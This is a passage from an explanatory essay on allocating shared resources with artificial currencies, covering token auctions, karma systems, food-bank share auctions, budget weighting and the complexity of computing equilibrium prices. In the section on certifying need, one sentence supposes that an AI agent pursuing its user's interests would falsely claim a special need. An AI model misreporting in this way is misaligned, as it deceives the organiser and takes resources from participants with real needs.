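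Like equal tokens in a one-off market, rationed claims can't show that Ana needs the cluster more than Ben does. The organiser also needs to know in advance how often urgent days occur, because the ration has to match. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) describes a general method, due to Artur Gorokh, Siddhartha Banerjee and Krishnamurthy Iyer, that uses artificial currency to imitate any mechanism that uses money, with an efficiency loss that shrinks towards zero. But the method requires extensive knowledge of people's value distributions, and it guarantees a participant nothing if the others don't play their equilibrium strategies.

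### What one participant can secure

Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer (2019), in *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market*, analysed a simpler design that needs no such knowledge. Everyone starts with a budget of credits, and in each round the highest bidder wins the item and pays their own bid. They studied how much a participant can secure even if everyone else bids to hurt her.

They measure this against her *ideal utility*, which is what she would get if she could choose her fair share of the days without competition. Ana would choose the days worth 3, so her ideal utility is 1.5 a day. She and Ben can't both reach that, since the slots are worth only 2.5 a day between them. Gorokh and colleagues proved that in the long run each participant can secure at least half of her ideal utility, without knowing anything about the others.

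For Ana, half of her ideal utility is 0.75 a day, which is worse than taking turns. The theorem is more useful when urgent days are rare. Suppose 100 people each need the cluster on a random one day in 100 and have no use for it otherwise. Under a rotation, a person has the cluster on a day she needs it only once in 10,000 days on average. Half of her ideal utility is 50 times what the rotation gives her.

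In a case like this, nobody can guarantee everyone much more than that. With $n$ people who each need the slot on a fraction $1/n$ of days, at least one person needs it on a fraction

$$1-(1-1/n)^n$$

of days, which is about 63% when $n$ is large. On the other days the slot is useless to everyone, so participants can't all get more than 63% of their ideal utility.

Several papers have tried to close the gap between 50% and 63%. Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain in *Online Resource Sharing* why a fixed bid can't secure more than 50%. Suppose the organiser issues one token per day in total, and Ana, one of many participants, bids the same amount on each urgent day. If she bids 2 tokens or more, her budget covers at most half of her fair share of days. If she bids less, the others have enough tokens to outbid her on at least half of all days. Random bids are harder to block on the same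 budget. If Ana draws each urgent bid uniformly at random between 0 and about 2.41 tokens, she secures 59%, and no strategy that draws from the same distribution every time can secure more than 60%.

*Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2025) changes the auction instead. Participants say only whether they want the slot, and the organiser picks at random among those who do. If $k$ people asked, the winner pays an amount proportional to $k/(k+1)$, which is up to twice as much as she would pay if unopposed. Someone who asks on the best $1/n$ of her days secures 62.5%. But if everyone does this, they finish with unspent tokens, and some would do better by changing their strategy. Raising prices by about 2% makes the strategy an approximate equilibrium when shares are equal, but lowers the guarantee to 61%.

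Tokens may not be necessary. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness* (Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos, 2023) studies a rule that gives the slot to whichever of today's requesters has received it least often. Under this rule, a participant can secure slightly more than half of her ideal utility in the worst case, and much more when values vary smoothly. With 200 participants, someone whose values are spread evenly over a range starting at zero can secure at least 90% by asking on the best 10% of her days. But participants can't show how urgent their requests are. If Ana and Ben each ask only on days when the slot is worth 3 to them, it goes unused a quarter of the time and each gets 1.125.

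These guarantees rely on one day's needs being independent of the next day's. If Ana's urgent days come in runs, her rivals can infer from today's request that tomorrow matters to her too, and block her. Fikioris and colleagues show that the share she can secure then falls roughly in proportion to a measure of how independent the days are. An AI agent halfway through a two-week project would be easy to predict. Some jobs also need the resource for several rounds in a row. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos, 2023) extends the guarantee of one half to these jobs, for which no mechanism can guarantee more.

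### Csóka's bound

Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, goes back to the ordinary first-price auction but lets bids depend on how many tokens and days are left. He also uses a different benchmark, the *fair floor*. To find Ana's floor when budgets are equal, imagine that all $n$ participants have her pattern of needs and that the slot always goes to whoever values it most. Her floor is $1/n$ of the total value:

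$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(V_1,\dots,V_n)\big],$$

where the $V$s are independent draws from her own distribution. With two participants and values of 3 or 1, this is 1.25.

Csóka proves that each participant can secure her floor against any joint strategy of the others, minus a daily loss that shrinks to zero as the number of days grows. A result in *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) implies that the floor is always at least 63% of ideal utility, so in the long run this guarantee is better than the earlier worst-case guarantees for first-price auctions.

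Suppose there are 100 days left and Ana and Ben have 50 tokens each. Csóka's formula has Ana bid about 0.55 tokens on a day worth 1, and a random amount between 0.55 and 1.38 on a day worth 3. If Ben tries to outbid her every day by bidding 1.39, he runs out of tokens after about 36 days. Ana then wins the other 64 days unopposed at an average value of 2, for a total of about 128, more than her floor of 125.

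The proof treats all of Ana's rivals as a single opponent with their combined budget. This works because whenever she loses, the rivals together pay exactly their highest bid. If winners paid the second-highest bid and several rivals outbid Ana, the winner could pay more than a single opponent would need to, and the proof would no longer work.

| Rule | Ana's strategy | Ideal utility secured, worst case | Value secured per day in the example |
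|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | none | can be close to zero | 1 |
| First-price auction | fixed bid | 50% | 0.75 |
| First-price auction | random bid | 59% | 0.88 |
| Request, price rises with competition | ask on best half of days | 62.5% | 0.94 |
| Request, fewest past wins goes first | ask on best half of days | just over 50%, or 67% for two people | 1 |
| First-price auction | bid adjusts to tokens and days left | 63% | 1.25 |

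In equilibrium, nobody settles for less than they can secure, so everyone gets at least their floor in the long run. Ana's and Ben's floors add up to 2.5, which is all the value available, so nothing is wasted. When people's needs follow different patterns, some value may be lost, but Csóka proves that no other way of allocating the slots could give every participant more than 1.283 times what they get in equilibrium.

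Suppose every day is worth 2 to Ana, while Ben's days are still worth 3 or 1. Their floors are 1 and 1.25. If Ben got the slot on about 45% of days, all worth 3 to him, Ana would get 1.09 and Ben 1.36. Both would then be 9% above their floors, so in this example they can lose at most 9% by using the auction.

The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. Under Csóka's formula for the loss, Ana's guaranteed total in the original example doesn't exceed what she would get by taking turns until about day 1,800, nearly five years in. The true loss is probably much smaller than the one in the proof. In a market that ran every minute, 1,800 rounds would take 30 hours, but the theorem requires an agent's needs to be independent between rounds, which they would hardly be from one minute to the next. The auction also needs an end date that everyone knows in advance.

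### Karma

In the auctions above, a spent token is gone. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) notes that most recent theory assumes a starting endowment that nobody can replenish. Karma systems recycle the tokens. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2022), participants lose karma when they take the resource and gain karma when they yield it. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the system can settle into a steady state and run indefinitely because the total number of tokens never changes.

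Suppose Ana and Ben each bid one karma token on urgent days, when the resource is worth 3 to them, and nothing on other days. The winner gives any token they bid to the other person, and a coin toss settles ties. Value is lost only when someone has an urgent day and no token. If they start with one token each, each averages about 1.18 a day. If they start with ten each, the average is 1.24, close to the maximum.

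This assumes that they keep bidding honestly. Once Ana holds 19 of the 20 tokens, the last one is worth little to her, so she may as well bid on a day worth 1. Elokda, Censi and colleagues proved that a steady pattern of bidding exists in which nobody gains by deviating, even when needs are correlated over time. They use numerical examples to assess how well it performs and have no guarantee like Csóka's.

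In 2023, Midhul Vuppalapati and colleagues presented a separate system, also called Karma, for sharing computing resources such as memory among users whose demand changes. Users earn credits when others borrow their unused capacity, and spend credits when they borrow. Users don't bid, so the credits record how much they have borrowed but not how urgently they needed it. The researchers proved that the system leaves no useful capacity idle, and that users who can't foresee their future demand gain nothing by overstating their current demand.

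Credits can let users reclaim resources they lent earlier. Suppose Ana and Ben are each entitled to 5 of 10 chips. In the first week, Ana needs none and Ben uses all 10. In the second week, both need 10. If they split the chips equally that week, Ben ends up with 15 chip-weeks and Ana with 5. If Ana can reclaim the 5 chips she lent, both end up with 10. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, call this priority for past lenders credit fairness. They prove that, even in a system without bids, a rule that treats everyone alike can combine credit fairness with Pareto efficiency, or with giving users no reason to misreport their demand, but not with both.

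### Truckloads of food

The best-known real-world example is Feeding America, which distributes donated food to more than 200 food banks, according to KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025). Until 2005, it offered each load to the food bank at the front of a queue ordered mostly by the number of poor people in each region. Headquarters knew little about what food banks got from local donors, as the American Economic Association explains, so some ended up far better stocked than others, often with too much of one kind of food.

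The economist Canice Prendergast helped design the replacement, which he describes in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2016). Food banks bid for truckloads in an artificial currency called shares. Conversable Economist's *How food banks use markets* (2017) reports two sealed-bid auctions every weekday, at noon and 4 p.m. Feeding America redistributes the spent shares every day, giving more to food banks with greater need. Small food banks can borrow shares, since a single truckload might take more shares than they have. Bids can be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load that nobody wants, much as Ana and Ben earned tokens for chores.

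Many directors feared that a market would favour the privileged over the needy, according to Works in Progress' *How market design can feed the poor*. One told Prendergast that he was a socialist and didn't believe in markets. But within half a year, 97% of food banks had won at least one load and headquarters was allocating over 35% more food, according to the economist Alexander Teytelboym, as quoted by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE). Prendergast puts the increase in supply at roughly 100 million pounds of food.

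The increase came at around the time of the change. That doesn't prove the auctions caused it, though donors may well give more when food banks claim their food quickly. Prendergast has better evidence that choice mattered. He found that food banks chose very different food under the auctions from what the old system had sent them, and that much of the gain came from some food banks preferring quality and others quantity.

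Samuel Altmann, an economist at Oxford, estimated the benefit of choice separately from any growth in supply. He used the bids to work out what each food bank needed at different times, then compared the auctions with the old system. He estimated that the auctions raised welfare as much as a 17.1% increase in the quantity of food would have. This is the most informative of the figures, although it depends on his model of how food banks bid. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from saving shares for urgent moments, because a market that started afresh each day would also let a food bank with plenty of potatoes bid for cereal.

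### Expiry, caps and newcomers

Tokens that become worthless on a fixed date encourage people to spend them whether or not they need anything. On the last day, Ana and Ben would both bid everything they had left, so if Ana had saved more, she would win the slot even if it was worth 1 to her and 3 to Ben. This hardly matters in a market that lasts a year, but it affects one slot in seven if the market restarts every week. Karma and Feeding America's shares avoid the problem because they have no expiry date.

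An organiser may still want tokens to expire, so that nobody can build up a huge balance. If tokens expired every midnight, Ana and Ben would be back to tossing a coin for 1 a day. Tokens that last longer preserve more of the gain from saving. But if they all expired at the end of each month, people would rush to spend them just before then. It would be better to issue some tokens each day and let each one last for 30 days. Even then, someone with one big deadline a year couldn't save up for it over the year.

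Hoarding does less immediate harm than it seems to, at least in an auction where spent tokens disappear. While Ana bids low, Ben wins slots for few tokens. The harm comes later, when she spends her savings, perhaps by taking every slot for a month that includes Ben's deadline. In a karma system, hoarding also takes tokens out of circulation. If Ana holds all 20, Ben cannot show that a day is urgent.

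One remedy is to cap balances, but a participant at the cap gets nothing for yielding, so she will start bidding on ordinary days. A tight cap also leaves little room for saving, as when Ana and Ben had only one token each. To stop someone from taking over the resource for weeks, the organiser could instead limit how many slots in a row one participant can win.

The organiser also has to decide who receives the tokens that winners pay. Giving them only to people who bid and lost would reward participants for bidding on slots they don't want. Dividing them equally among everyone avoids this and gives each person a steady income, even those who rarely bid. It also helps restore equality, since someone who has spent everything gets as much of each payment as someone with a large balance.

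People who join later also need tokens. In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, everyone starts with the average balance that the system is meant to maintain. Giving newcomers the same amount would keep the average constant, but anyone with a smaller balance would gain by leaving and rejoining under a new name.

Newcomers are harder to accommodate in auctions with a fixed last day. Fikioris and colleagues point out that the organiser can restart such a market without a large loss only at its planned end. The rule that favours whoever has had the fewest slots can be reset on any day with little weakening of its guarantees, but the reset erases the priority of anyone who has been giving way for weeks and was about to need the slot.

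## When should some people get larger budgets?

Feeding America gives more shares to food banks with greater need, and Google gives more credits to teams whose work it ranks higher. Organisers usually favour some participants for one of three reasons. A participant may need more, like a blind user whose AI agent has to turn every page into speech. A participant may have earned more through seniority or contribution, like a partner who paid for 60% of a computing cluster. Or a rule may give some participants priority, as when a university gives history majors first claim on history seminars.

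An agent that acts for a family of four should probably get four budgets, because that gives each person the same amount.

### Tokens, discounts and reserved supply

Suppose again that Ana's utility is 4 per unit of compute and 1 per unit of data, while Ben's is 2 and 1. The organiser wants Ana to have more compute, and could double her tokens, halve the price she pays for compute, or give her half the compute before the market opens. In each case, Ana gets all the compute and Ben gets all the data. The three methods give different results if the organiser favours her more strongly.

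| Ana's advantage | Ana gets | Ben gets | Utilities (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens to Ben's 1 | all compute, 6/11 of data | 5/11 of data | 4.55, 0.45 |
| Pays a tenth of the price for compute | all compute | all data | 4, 1 |
| All compute reserved for her | all compute, 1/2 of data | 1/2 of data | 4.5, 0.5 |

Extra tokens also help Ana get data, even if the reason for favouring her concerned only compute. Reserving compute for her has the same effect, because she can then spend her own token on data.

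The discount limits Ana's advantage to compute, but it can waste resources because people no longer face the same relative prices. Suppose a unit of compute were worth only 1.5 to Ana, and she paid a quarter of the price for it. She would still buy all the compute, but she and Ben would both be better off if she traded half of it to him for 0.8 units of data.

Ben envies Ana in every row of the table, but each tool leaves part of the no-envy guarantee in place. With a discount, nobody envies a person who pays the same prices or higher ones. With a reservation, nobody envies what others bought, though they may envy what others received in advance. With unequal budgets $b_i$ and linear utilities, the guarantee becomes

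$$\frac{u_i(x_i)}{b_i} \ge \frac{u_i(x_k)}{b_k} \quad \text{for all } i, k,$$

where $u_i(x_k)$ is the value of $k$'s bundle to participant $i$. If Ana has 2 tokens and Ben has 1, Ben may envy her whole bundle but not half of it, because he could have bought half. Everyone can also afford a share of the whole supply in proportion to their budget.

The weighted guarantee holds for any budgets, including absurd ones. It shows that the allocation respects the claims those budgets represent, but the organiser still has to justify the claims.

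### Unequal claims on whole items

Half of Ana's bundle means little if the bundle is a single item that can't be divided, such as a diamond. *Competitive Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods and Generic Budgets* (Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen, 2017) proposes two other standards. The first counts envy as *justified* only if it is towards someone with a smaller budget. As in A-CEEI, no equilibrium produces justified envy. The second compares one person with a group. In equilibrium, someone with 5 tokens never envies the combined holdings of two people with 2 tokens each, because 5 tokens would have been enough to buy both bundles.

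Their other standard extends the maximin share. Suppose Ana has at least a fraction $\ell/d$ of all the tokens. She imagines dividing the items into $d$ bundles and receiving the worst $\ell$ of them. An equilibrium guarantees her at least that much. The $d$ bundles together cost no more than all the tokens, so the cheapest $\ell$ cost no more than she has. If she has two-thirds of the tokens and values three items at 1, 2 and 3, she is guaranteed a value of at least 3.

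These guarantees are useful only if an equilibrium exists. Babaioff and colleagues look for exact equilibria with *generic* budgets, meaning budgets without the exact coincidences that tiny random changes would remove. For two people with additive values (a bundle is worth the sum of its items), an equilibrium always exists if the budgets are almost, but not exactly, equal. If the two people have identical preferences, generic budgets are enough, however unequal the budgets are. The case of two people with different preferences and very different budgets remained open. Segal-Halevi found an example with four people that has no equilibrium even with generic budgets. Generic budgets are also not always enough when values aren't additive. Babaioff and colleagues study that case in a companion paper, *Competitive Equilibrium with Generic Budgets* (2019).

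Equilibria seem easier to find in real cases. Babaioff and colleagues tested their price-adjustment procedure on 14 problems, each with three to nine people, from Spliddit, a website for dividing goods. With equal budgets, the procedure found an equilibrium in fewer than half of the problems. It found one in every problem when the budgets were 100, 103, 106 and so on, and also when they were 100, 200, 300 and so on.

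I'd worry more about what the extra tokens buy.

In another of their examples, Ana has 5/8 of the tokens and Ben has 3/8. She values two items at 100 and 101, and he values them at 1 and 1,000. Ana always gets the second item because she can outbid Ben for it. Her larger budget barely benefits her, but it deprives Ben of almost all the value he could have had. The result would be the same if she had only 51% of the tokens.

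When each person wants one whole item, a larger budget in effect lets its holder choose earlier. A Hylland–Zeckhauser lottery makes the advantage proportional again. If Ana has 2 tokens, Ben has 1 and both want the only slot, a guaranteed slot costs 3 tokens, so Ana gets a two-thirds chance and Ben gets one-third.

### How much extra?

Dworkin's hypothetical insurance market is one way to decide how much extra a disadvantaged person should get. In this market, people with equal budgets can buy insurance against disabilities. They know how common and how serious each disability is, but not who will have it. Compensation should match the cover that the average person would buy, and everyone's premiums should pay for it. In the version for differences in talent, people know their abilities but not what income those abilities will bring.

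Suppose 100 people share a cluster and have one token each. Ten of them have a disability that doubles the compute they need for any task. If insurance is sold at fair odds, a person choosing in advance would pick budgets $a$ (without the disability) and $d$ (with it) to maximise

$$0.9\,u(a) + 0.1\,u(d/2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.9a + 0.1d = 1,$$

where $u$ is the value of getting a given amount of work done. Someone who wanted to get the same amount done either way would choose 1.82 tokens with the disability and 0.91 without. With $u(w) = -1/w$, which is less cautious, the budgets would be 1.36 and 0.96. With $u(w) = \log w$, the person would buy no insurance at all.

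Someone who cared only about the average amount of work would go further and take every token from disabled people, because a token achieves twice as much for anyone else. John Roemer objected in the 1980s that Dworkin's insurance could harm the people it was meant to help. Dworkin wasn't aiming at equal welfare, so he could accept incomplete compensation, and he expected most people to insure against serious disabilities. But the amount of compensation still depends on attitudes to risk, which seem a strange basis for deciding what a blind person is owed.

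Critics also object that nobody actually bought the insurance, so it is unclear why its terms should bind anyone. And average cover may be far too low for a pianist who would have insured her hands for much more. The thought experiment at least makes an organiser set compensation by a general rule, without favouring particular people.

### Priority-specific prices

If some people should come first, the organiser can make each person's prices depend on their priority. *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities* (He, Miralles and colleagues, 2018) describes a market of this kind, in which people use token money to buy chances of getting an item, such as a school place. The Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism is the special case without priorities.

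Kornbluth and Kushnir use a similar rule for whole course schedules. Each course has a cutoff level of priority. Students above it get a seat for free if they want one, students at the cutoff pay a price, and students below it can't afford a seat. A single number $t_c$ for course $c$ sets the price at every priority level $r$:

$$p_{c,r} = \max\{t_c - (r-1)\bar{b},\; 0\},$$

where $\bar{b}$ is slightly more than the largest budget. If $\bar{b}$ is 1.25 and $t_c$ is 1.9, students at level 1 face a price of 1.9, which nobody can pay. Students at level 2 pay 0.65, and students at level 3 pay nothing. Because there is still only one number to find per course, Budish's bound on the clearing error stays the same however many levels there are.

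The resulting allocation is *approximately stable*. If we treat each course as full at its actual enrolment, no student wants to drop a course, and no student can get a better schedule by taking seats from people with lower priority. The EF1 guarantee also holds, but only for envy towards people with the same or lower priority in every course.

Respecting priorities can make everyone worse off. Suppose statistics and biology have one seat each. Ana prefers statistics but has priority in biology, and Ben prefers biology but has priority in statistics. If each course costs 1 token with priority and 2 without, both students get their second choice. Prices of zero would also clear the market and give both their first choice, so how well the students do depends on which equilibrium the software finds.

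For the simulations described earlier, Kornbluth and Kushnir used spring 2019 records for 756 courses. They gave priority by year of study first and department second, and assumed that a schedule's value is the sum of its courses' values. Under the market, 9.4% of students envied someone with the same or lower priority, compared with 17.5% under the serial dictatorship with reserved seats. Under the dictatorship, 16.8% of students would have gained from a seat held by someone with lower priority, which cannot happen under the market.

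First-year students were the exception to the general improvement. More of them preferred the dictatorship, partly because older students got about 150 more seats under the market.

The comparison also shows why reserving supply is difficult. Lower-priority students take seats if the organiser reserves too few, and seats stay empty if the organiser reserves too many. Kornbluth and Kushnir gave the dictatorship reserves based on simulated demand. With the university's own initial reserves instead, 70% of the students whose schedules differed between mechanisms preferred the market and 24% preferred the dictatorship. In practice, departments release unclaimed seats later, so the real system probably performs between the two versions.

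### Who certifies need?

A registrar knows every student's year and department, and Kornbluth and Kushnir assume that students can't misreport them. Need is harder to verify. Suppose 100 participants compete for one divisible resource, and anyone who claims a special need gets two tokens instead of one. If ten people claim, each of them gets 1.8% of the resource and everyone else gets 0.9%. If all 100 claim, everyone is back to 1%, including the ten who really need more. If everyone but one honest person claims, that person gets 0.5%. An AI agent that only pursues its user's interests would claim a special need whether or not the user had one.

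Someone has to check claims of greater need. A doctor or a public agency can certify a disability, but people then have to disclose private facts, and the people with the best paperwork may not have the greatest need. A formula based on public data avoids individual claims but can miss relevant differences in need. As Tokarski (2026) notes in *Targeting Without Transfers*, the size of the population a food bank serves doesn't show how generous its local donors are.

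### What choices can reveal

Tokarski asks whether an organiser can identify the people in greatest need from their choices alone. Choices made without money show only relative preferences, but if people in greater need tend to be less picky, the organiser can treat being less picky as a sign of need.

Suppose 100 people share 100 units of compute and 100 units of data. Fifty have a broad need and value a unit of either good at about 10, though half slightly prefer compute and half slightly prefer data. The other fifty are specialists. Half want only compute and half want only data, and they value each unit of the good they want at 6. In an equal-budget market, everyone gets 2 units of their favourite good.

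The organiser could instead offer everyone a choice between 1.5 units of one good and a bundle with 1.25 units of each. Specialists would take the single good, which is worth 9 to them, over the bundle, which is worth 7.5. People with a broad need would take the bundle, which is worth about 25 to them, compared with 20 in the ordinary market. Total welfare would rise from about 1,600 to about 1,700. Because everyone chooses from the same menu, nobody has to prove their need or envies what someone else receives.

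The bundle is inefficient because most people who take it would rather have more of one good and less of the other. If their second choice were worth only 7 a unit, the bundle would be worth 21.25 to each of them. They would gain 1.25 each while the specialists still lost 3, and total welfare would fall. The bundle therefore raises total welfare only if people in greater need are much less picky. The organiser also has to prevent trading, because otherwise two specialists could each take a bundle and swap goods.

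If people in greater need are pickier, bundles favour people in less need, and Tokarski finds that the equal-budget market is often the best an organiser can do. Needier people could plausibly be either more or less picky. Tokarski cites research by Cook and colleagues which found that poorer households were less selective about affordable housing. But a family may insist on a bilingual school because their child particularly needs one. An organiser would need evidence about the people in its own market before offering a bundle.

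### Meeting need outside the market

An organiser can also keep budgets equal and meet special needs before the market opens. The blind user's agent could get enough compute to turn text into speech, then compete for everything else with the same budget as other agents. This guarantees that the user gets the help, whereas what extra tokens can buy depends on prices. It also limits the damage from a mistaken or dishonest certificate to one resource. All agents keep the ordinary no-envy guarantee for what they buy in the market.

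Tokarski gives another reason not to rely on larger budgets. If everyone faces the same prices, doubling a group's tokens doubles how much of each good its members can buy, even if they have a special need for only one. He proves that an organiser who wants to maximise total welfare can almost always do better by choosing a separate mix of goods for each group. But the organiser must know how much each group values each good, and the best division may give some groups nothing.

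Separate provision works best when the need is specific and easy to measure. A larger budget works better when a disability makes many tasks slightly harder, because the organiser can't easily list what would help and the person affected can better decide how to spend the extra tokens. A larger budget also suits the partner who paid for 60% of the cluster. She has a claim to a share of the whole pool, and a contract can set the size of that share without anyone judging her needs.

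## How hard is it to compute the prices?

Whatever budgets an organiser chooses, a computer has to find prices that clear the market. A few lines of algebra were enough for Ana and Ben's compute and data. In larger markets, the difficulty can depend on seemingly minor details, such as whether participants report two levels of satisfaction or three.

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast, or *polynomial-time*, if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For example, doubling the number of participants might multiply the time by four or eight.

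### Looking for something that must exist

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that the Hylland–Zeckhauser lottery market has equilibrium prices, but it doesn't provide a way to find them. The class PPAD consists of problems like this, in which a solution always exists and the task is to find it.

Suppose a building has $2^{100}$ rooms. Each room has at most one door in and one door out, and a short program computes where any room's doors lead. You start in a room that has a door out but no door in. As you walk, you can never return to a room you have visited, so you must reach a dead end. But the walk could take $2^{100}$ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion rooms a second. Nobody knows a shortcut that works in every building.

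A problem is in PPAD if a fast algorithm can turn it into a building of this kind. It is *PPAD-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would also let us find dead ends quickly in every such building, and *PPAD-complete* if it is both in PPAD and PPAD-hard. The best-known PPAD-complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Most researchers believe that PPAD-hard problems have no fast algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

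FIXP, the corresponding class for exact solutions, covers fixed points of rules built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. As Liu and colleagues explain, PPAD corresponds to the rules that use only linear arithmetic, maximum and minimum, so FIXP is at least as hard. The linear rule $x \to 1 - x/2$ has the fixed point 2/3, which a computer can store as a fraction, but the rule $x \to 1/(1+x)$, which uses division, has the irrational fixed point $(\sqrt{5}-1)/2$.

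### Where the difficulty starts

Prices in linear Fisher markets are easy to compute. The Eisenberg–Gale program is convex, so an algorithm that keeps improving its solution can't get stuck at one that is only locally best. Nikhil Devanur, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues gave a fast algorithm for exact prices in 2002.

Finding prices, even ones that only approximately clear the market, can become PPAD-hard if participants value extra units of a good less once they have enough of it. Braverman and colleagues report that Argyrios Deligkas and colleagues proved this in 2024.

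In the Hylland–Zeckhauser market, the difficulty of computing prices depends partly on how many different values each participant assigns to the items. Vazirani and Yannakakis found a fast, exact algorithm for the case where each participant uses only two values, such as 1 for acceptable items and 0 for the rest. Two values can be enough to capture the gains from trade. Suppose Ana and Ben mark only slot A as acceptable, while Cara marks A and B. With A priced at 2 tokens and the other slots free, Ana and Ben each get half of A and half of C, and Cara gets B, as in the first equilibrium they reached with full utilities. But if Cara's agent marks only A, all three share it equally and the gains from trade disappear.

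Thomas Chen, Xi Chen and colleagues showed in 2022 that computing the prices is PPAD-hard with four values per participant, if the permitted error must shrink as the market grows. Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*, proved that three values are enough to make it hard. This holds even if everyone uses the same three values, such as 0, 1/2 and 1. It also holds if each participant wants only a limited number of items and only a limited number of participants want each item.

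Exact prices are even harder to compute. Vazirani and Yannakakis proved that the problem is in the complexity class FIXP and conjectured that it is FIXP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in that class. Liu and colleagues proved the conjecture. In one market with five people, five items and values of 0, 1/2 and 1, every exact equilibrium has an irrational price. In practice, an organiser therefore has to accept some approximation.

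### How a market can imitate a circuit

The hardness proofs turn a circuit into a market. In a *generalized circuit*, each node has a value between 0 and 1, and gates relate these values, for example by requiring one node to equal the sum of two others. The wires can form loops, so a computer can't work through the circuit from start to finish. Finding values that approximately satisfy every gate is PPAD-complete.

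Panageas and colleagues store the value of each node in the prices of a group of items. To send a signal from node $u$ to node $v$, they add participants whose first choice is an expensive item at $v$ and whose second choice is a cheap item at $u$. These participants can't afford the expensive item with certainty, so they buy a chance of each. If the cheap item's price rises, they have fewer tokens left for the expensive one. As the value at $u$ goes from 0 to 1, their combined spending at $v$ falls from about 3 tokens to about 1. The same effect made slot B a Giffen good for Cara. With enough of these participants, anyone who found market-clearing prices could read off a solution to the circuit.

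This can't happen when each participant rates every item as either acceptable or unacceptable, because nobody has a second-best item to mix in. Participants want the highest possible probability of getting an acceptable item, so they buy the cheapest acceptable ones.

### Does a rough answer make it easier?

An organiser might accept prices that are slightly wrong. In an *$\epsilon$-approximate* equilibrium of the lottery market, every participant still gets exactly one item, but their lottery may cost up to $1+\epsilon$ tokens, and its expected utility may be up to $\epsilon$ below that of the best lottery they could buy with one token. Utilities lie between 0 and 1.

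Proving hardness for a fixed $\epsilon$ is difficult because small errors add up. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, a million participants could together spend 10,000 tokens on items they don't want. If all this spending fell on a few groups of items, it could completely break the parts of the circuit that those groups represent. The proof therefore needs circuits that remain hard to solve when a small fraction of the gates fail.

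Yakov Babichenko, Christos Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein conjectured that such circuits exist. Their conjecture is called PCP-for-PPAD, after the PCP theorem for the class NP. As stated in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026), the conjecture is that for some constants $\tau$ and $\gamma$, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the gates to within $\tau$. The fraction $\gamma$ can't be large, because *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) shows that versions of the problem become easy once enough gates may fail.

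Braverman and colleagues proved that if the conjecture is true, finding an approximate equilibrium of the lottery market is PPAD-hard for some fixed $\epsilon$. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) makes a similar connection for Fisher markets with equal budgets in which participants can use only a limited amount of each good. For a broad class of Fisher markets, the converse also holds, so proving this kind of hardness for them would prove the conjecture.

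On 25 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in a preprint. Later papers vary in how far they rely on it. Liu and colleagues count the conjecture as proved, which makes the result of Braverman and colleagues unconditional. Panageas and colleagues mention the announcement but still present their fixed-error result as conditional. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, write only that the preprint "reports a proof", and *Fixed Sets*, from October, still lists the conjecture as an assumption. For now, it seems safest to say that a proof has been announced but is not yet generally accepted.

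Braverman and colleagues also show, without relying on the conjecture, that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for some fixed $\epsilon$ if participants may choose slightly worse lotteries but may not spend tokens on items that are worthless to them. The extra condition seems reasonable, since a competent AI agent wouldn't spend tokens on something its user can't use.

None of these results rules out a fast algorithm with a moderate error, because the $\epsilon$ in the proofs may be tiny.

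### What an error of 0.0755 costs a participant

Liu and colleagues give a fast algorithm whose error is at most 0.0755211 plus any margin the organiser chooses. The algorithm takes longer when the margin is smaller. An earlier version of their work had an error of $1/e$ (about 0.37).

The error scale runs from 0 for a participant's least favourite item to 1 for their favourite. Losing 0.0755 is as bad as a 7.55% chance of getting your least favourite item instead of your favourite. If the best lottery Ana could afford is worth 0.5, she gets at least 0.424, a loss of up to 15%. If it is worth only 0.1, she could lose three-quarters of it. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people who want scarce, expensive items.

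Some envy is also possible. Another participant's lottery may cost up to 1.0755 tokens. Ana could mix that lottery with a free item to bring the cost down to one token, and the mixture would keep at least 93% of the lottery's value to her. So if her best affordable lottery is worth 0.5 to her, nobody else's can be worth more than 0.538. In the worst case, a participant values another person's lottery about 0.146 more than their own.

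The same reasoning limits the waste. In any other assignment, at least one person's lottery would cost no more than 1.0755 tokens at the current prices, so that person would gain at most 0.146. Some people could still gain a lot without making anyone else worse off. Liu and colleagues show that when utilities are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average utility in a large market is almost certainly at least about 0.889.

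### Nash bargaining as a substitute

Thorben Tröbst and Vijay Vazirani proved that finding a lottery that is both efficient and envy-free is also PPAD-complete, so it doesn't help an organiser to give up on equilibrium prices and look for such a lottery directly. Any fast method will probably have to relax either efficiency or envy-freeness.

*Nash bargaining* keeps efficiency. It chooses the lotteries that maximise the product of everyone's utilities:

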